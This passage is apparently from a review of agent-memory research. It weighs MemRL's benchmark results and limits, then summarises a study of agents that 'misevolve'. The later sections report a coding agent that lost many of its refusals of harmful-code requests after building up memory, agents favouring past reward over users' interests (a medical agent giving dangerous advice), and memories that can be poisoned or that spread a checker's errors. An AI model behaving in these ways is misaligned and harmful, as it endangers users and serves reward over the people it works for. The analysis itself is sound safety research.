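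Comparing MemRL with the "no memory" column exaggerates the benefit, because those agents didn't get ten rounds of feedback. A fairer comparison is with an agent that has no memory but makes ten separate attempts. On average, that agent solved 74.3% of tasks at least once, against 79.8% for MemRL over its ten rounds.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the agent seems mainly to have remembered the questions. The questions have little in common, and an agent that could consult only its own earlier attempts at the same question did just as well (61.0% against 60.6%). Shengtao Zhang's team accepts that this gain comes from memorisation. They report that the finished memory also raised another model, Qwen3-235B, from 15.0% to 53.1% on the exam. Qwen was probably copying many of the solutions, because the memory came from the same questions, but the team takes the result as evidence of general problem-solving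 patterns.

Tests on unseen tasks are more informative. With its memory frozen, MemRL solved an average of 79.4% of tasks across four benchmarks, compared with 76.6% for MemP and 70.9% without memory. Some leads were small, such as on ALFWorld, where MemRL solved 97.9% of tasks and plain similarity search solved 95.0%, a difference of four tasks out of 140. The best evidence comes from a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, which solved 45.7% of the unseen ALFWorld tasks with MemRL but only 31.4% with MemP or no memory.

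The learned utilities predicted success. The agent solved 21.5% of tasks when it used the memories with the lowest utilities and 88.1% when it used those with the highest. About 12% of the highest-utility memories were records of failures, presumably near misses with a useful lesson. Similarity still mattered, and in the operating-system tasks, weighting similarity and utility equally worked better than using either alone. The extra calculations took almost no time compared with running the language model.

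#### Limits

The update gives the same reward to every memory the agent used, so if one of three memories solves the problem, the other two get equal credit. Long tasks make this worse because the only feedback on many decisions is a single result at the end. MemRL also needs related tasks to learn from, and a model that succeeds often enough to produce useful memories. The team avoided combinations such as GPT-4o-mini on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model started at about 4%.

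Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a much poorer result in *SKILLRL* when they ran MemRL on ALFWorld with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. MemRL solved 21.4% of tasks, compared with 14.8% for the model alone and 41.4% for MemP. *SKILLRL*'s own method solved 89.9%, but it also retrains the model, so we can learn little about MemRL from that comparison. MemP's lead is more worrying because MemP used the same small model, so the model's size can't fully explain MemRL's poor result.

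### What else an agent may learn

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues studied agents that become less safe as they improve. Most of the team worked at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, SJTU or both, and Weinan Zhang is ninth of eleven authors. The team let a coding agent build up a memory over three rounds of ordinary programming problems, without attacking it or training it to misbehave, and then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate for such requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

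They also wrote 40 test cases in which an agent's memory linked an action with good past ratings. In one, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had been rated highly told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models favored past success over the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote these memories by hand to trigger the problem, so the figure doesn't show how often it would happen in normal use.

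The finding matters for MemRL, which ranks memories by past reward. If the reward were a customer's rating, an agent that once got a top rating for giving a refund would tend to recall that case and offer another refund. MemRL's experiments measured only whether agents completed their tasks, not whether its memories also weaken refusals.

Shengtao Zhang and colleagues do discuss a related danger. If the program that checks the agent's work accepts a wrong answer, the resulting memory gets a high utility and the mistake spreads to other tasks. An attacker could also plant such a memory. They add that an operator who finds a bad memory can delete it without disturbing the good ones, which would be much harder if the agent had learned it by changing the model itself. Both papers present the joint conclusions of large teams, not Weinan Zhang's personal view of the risks of AI.
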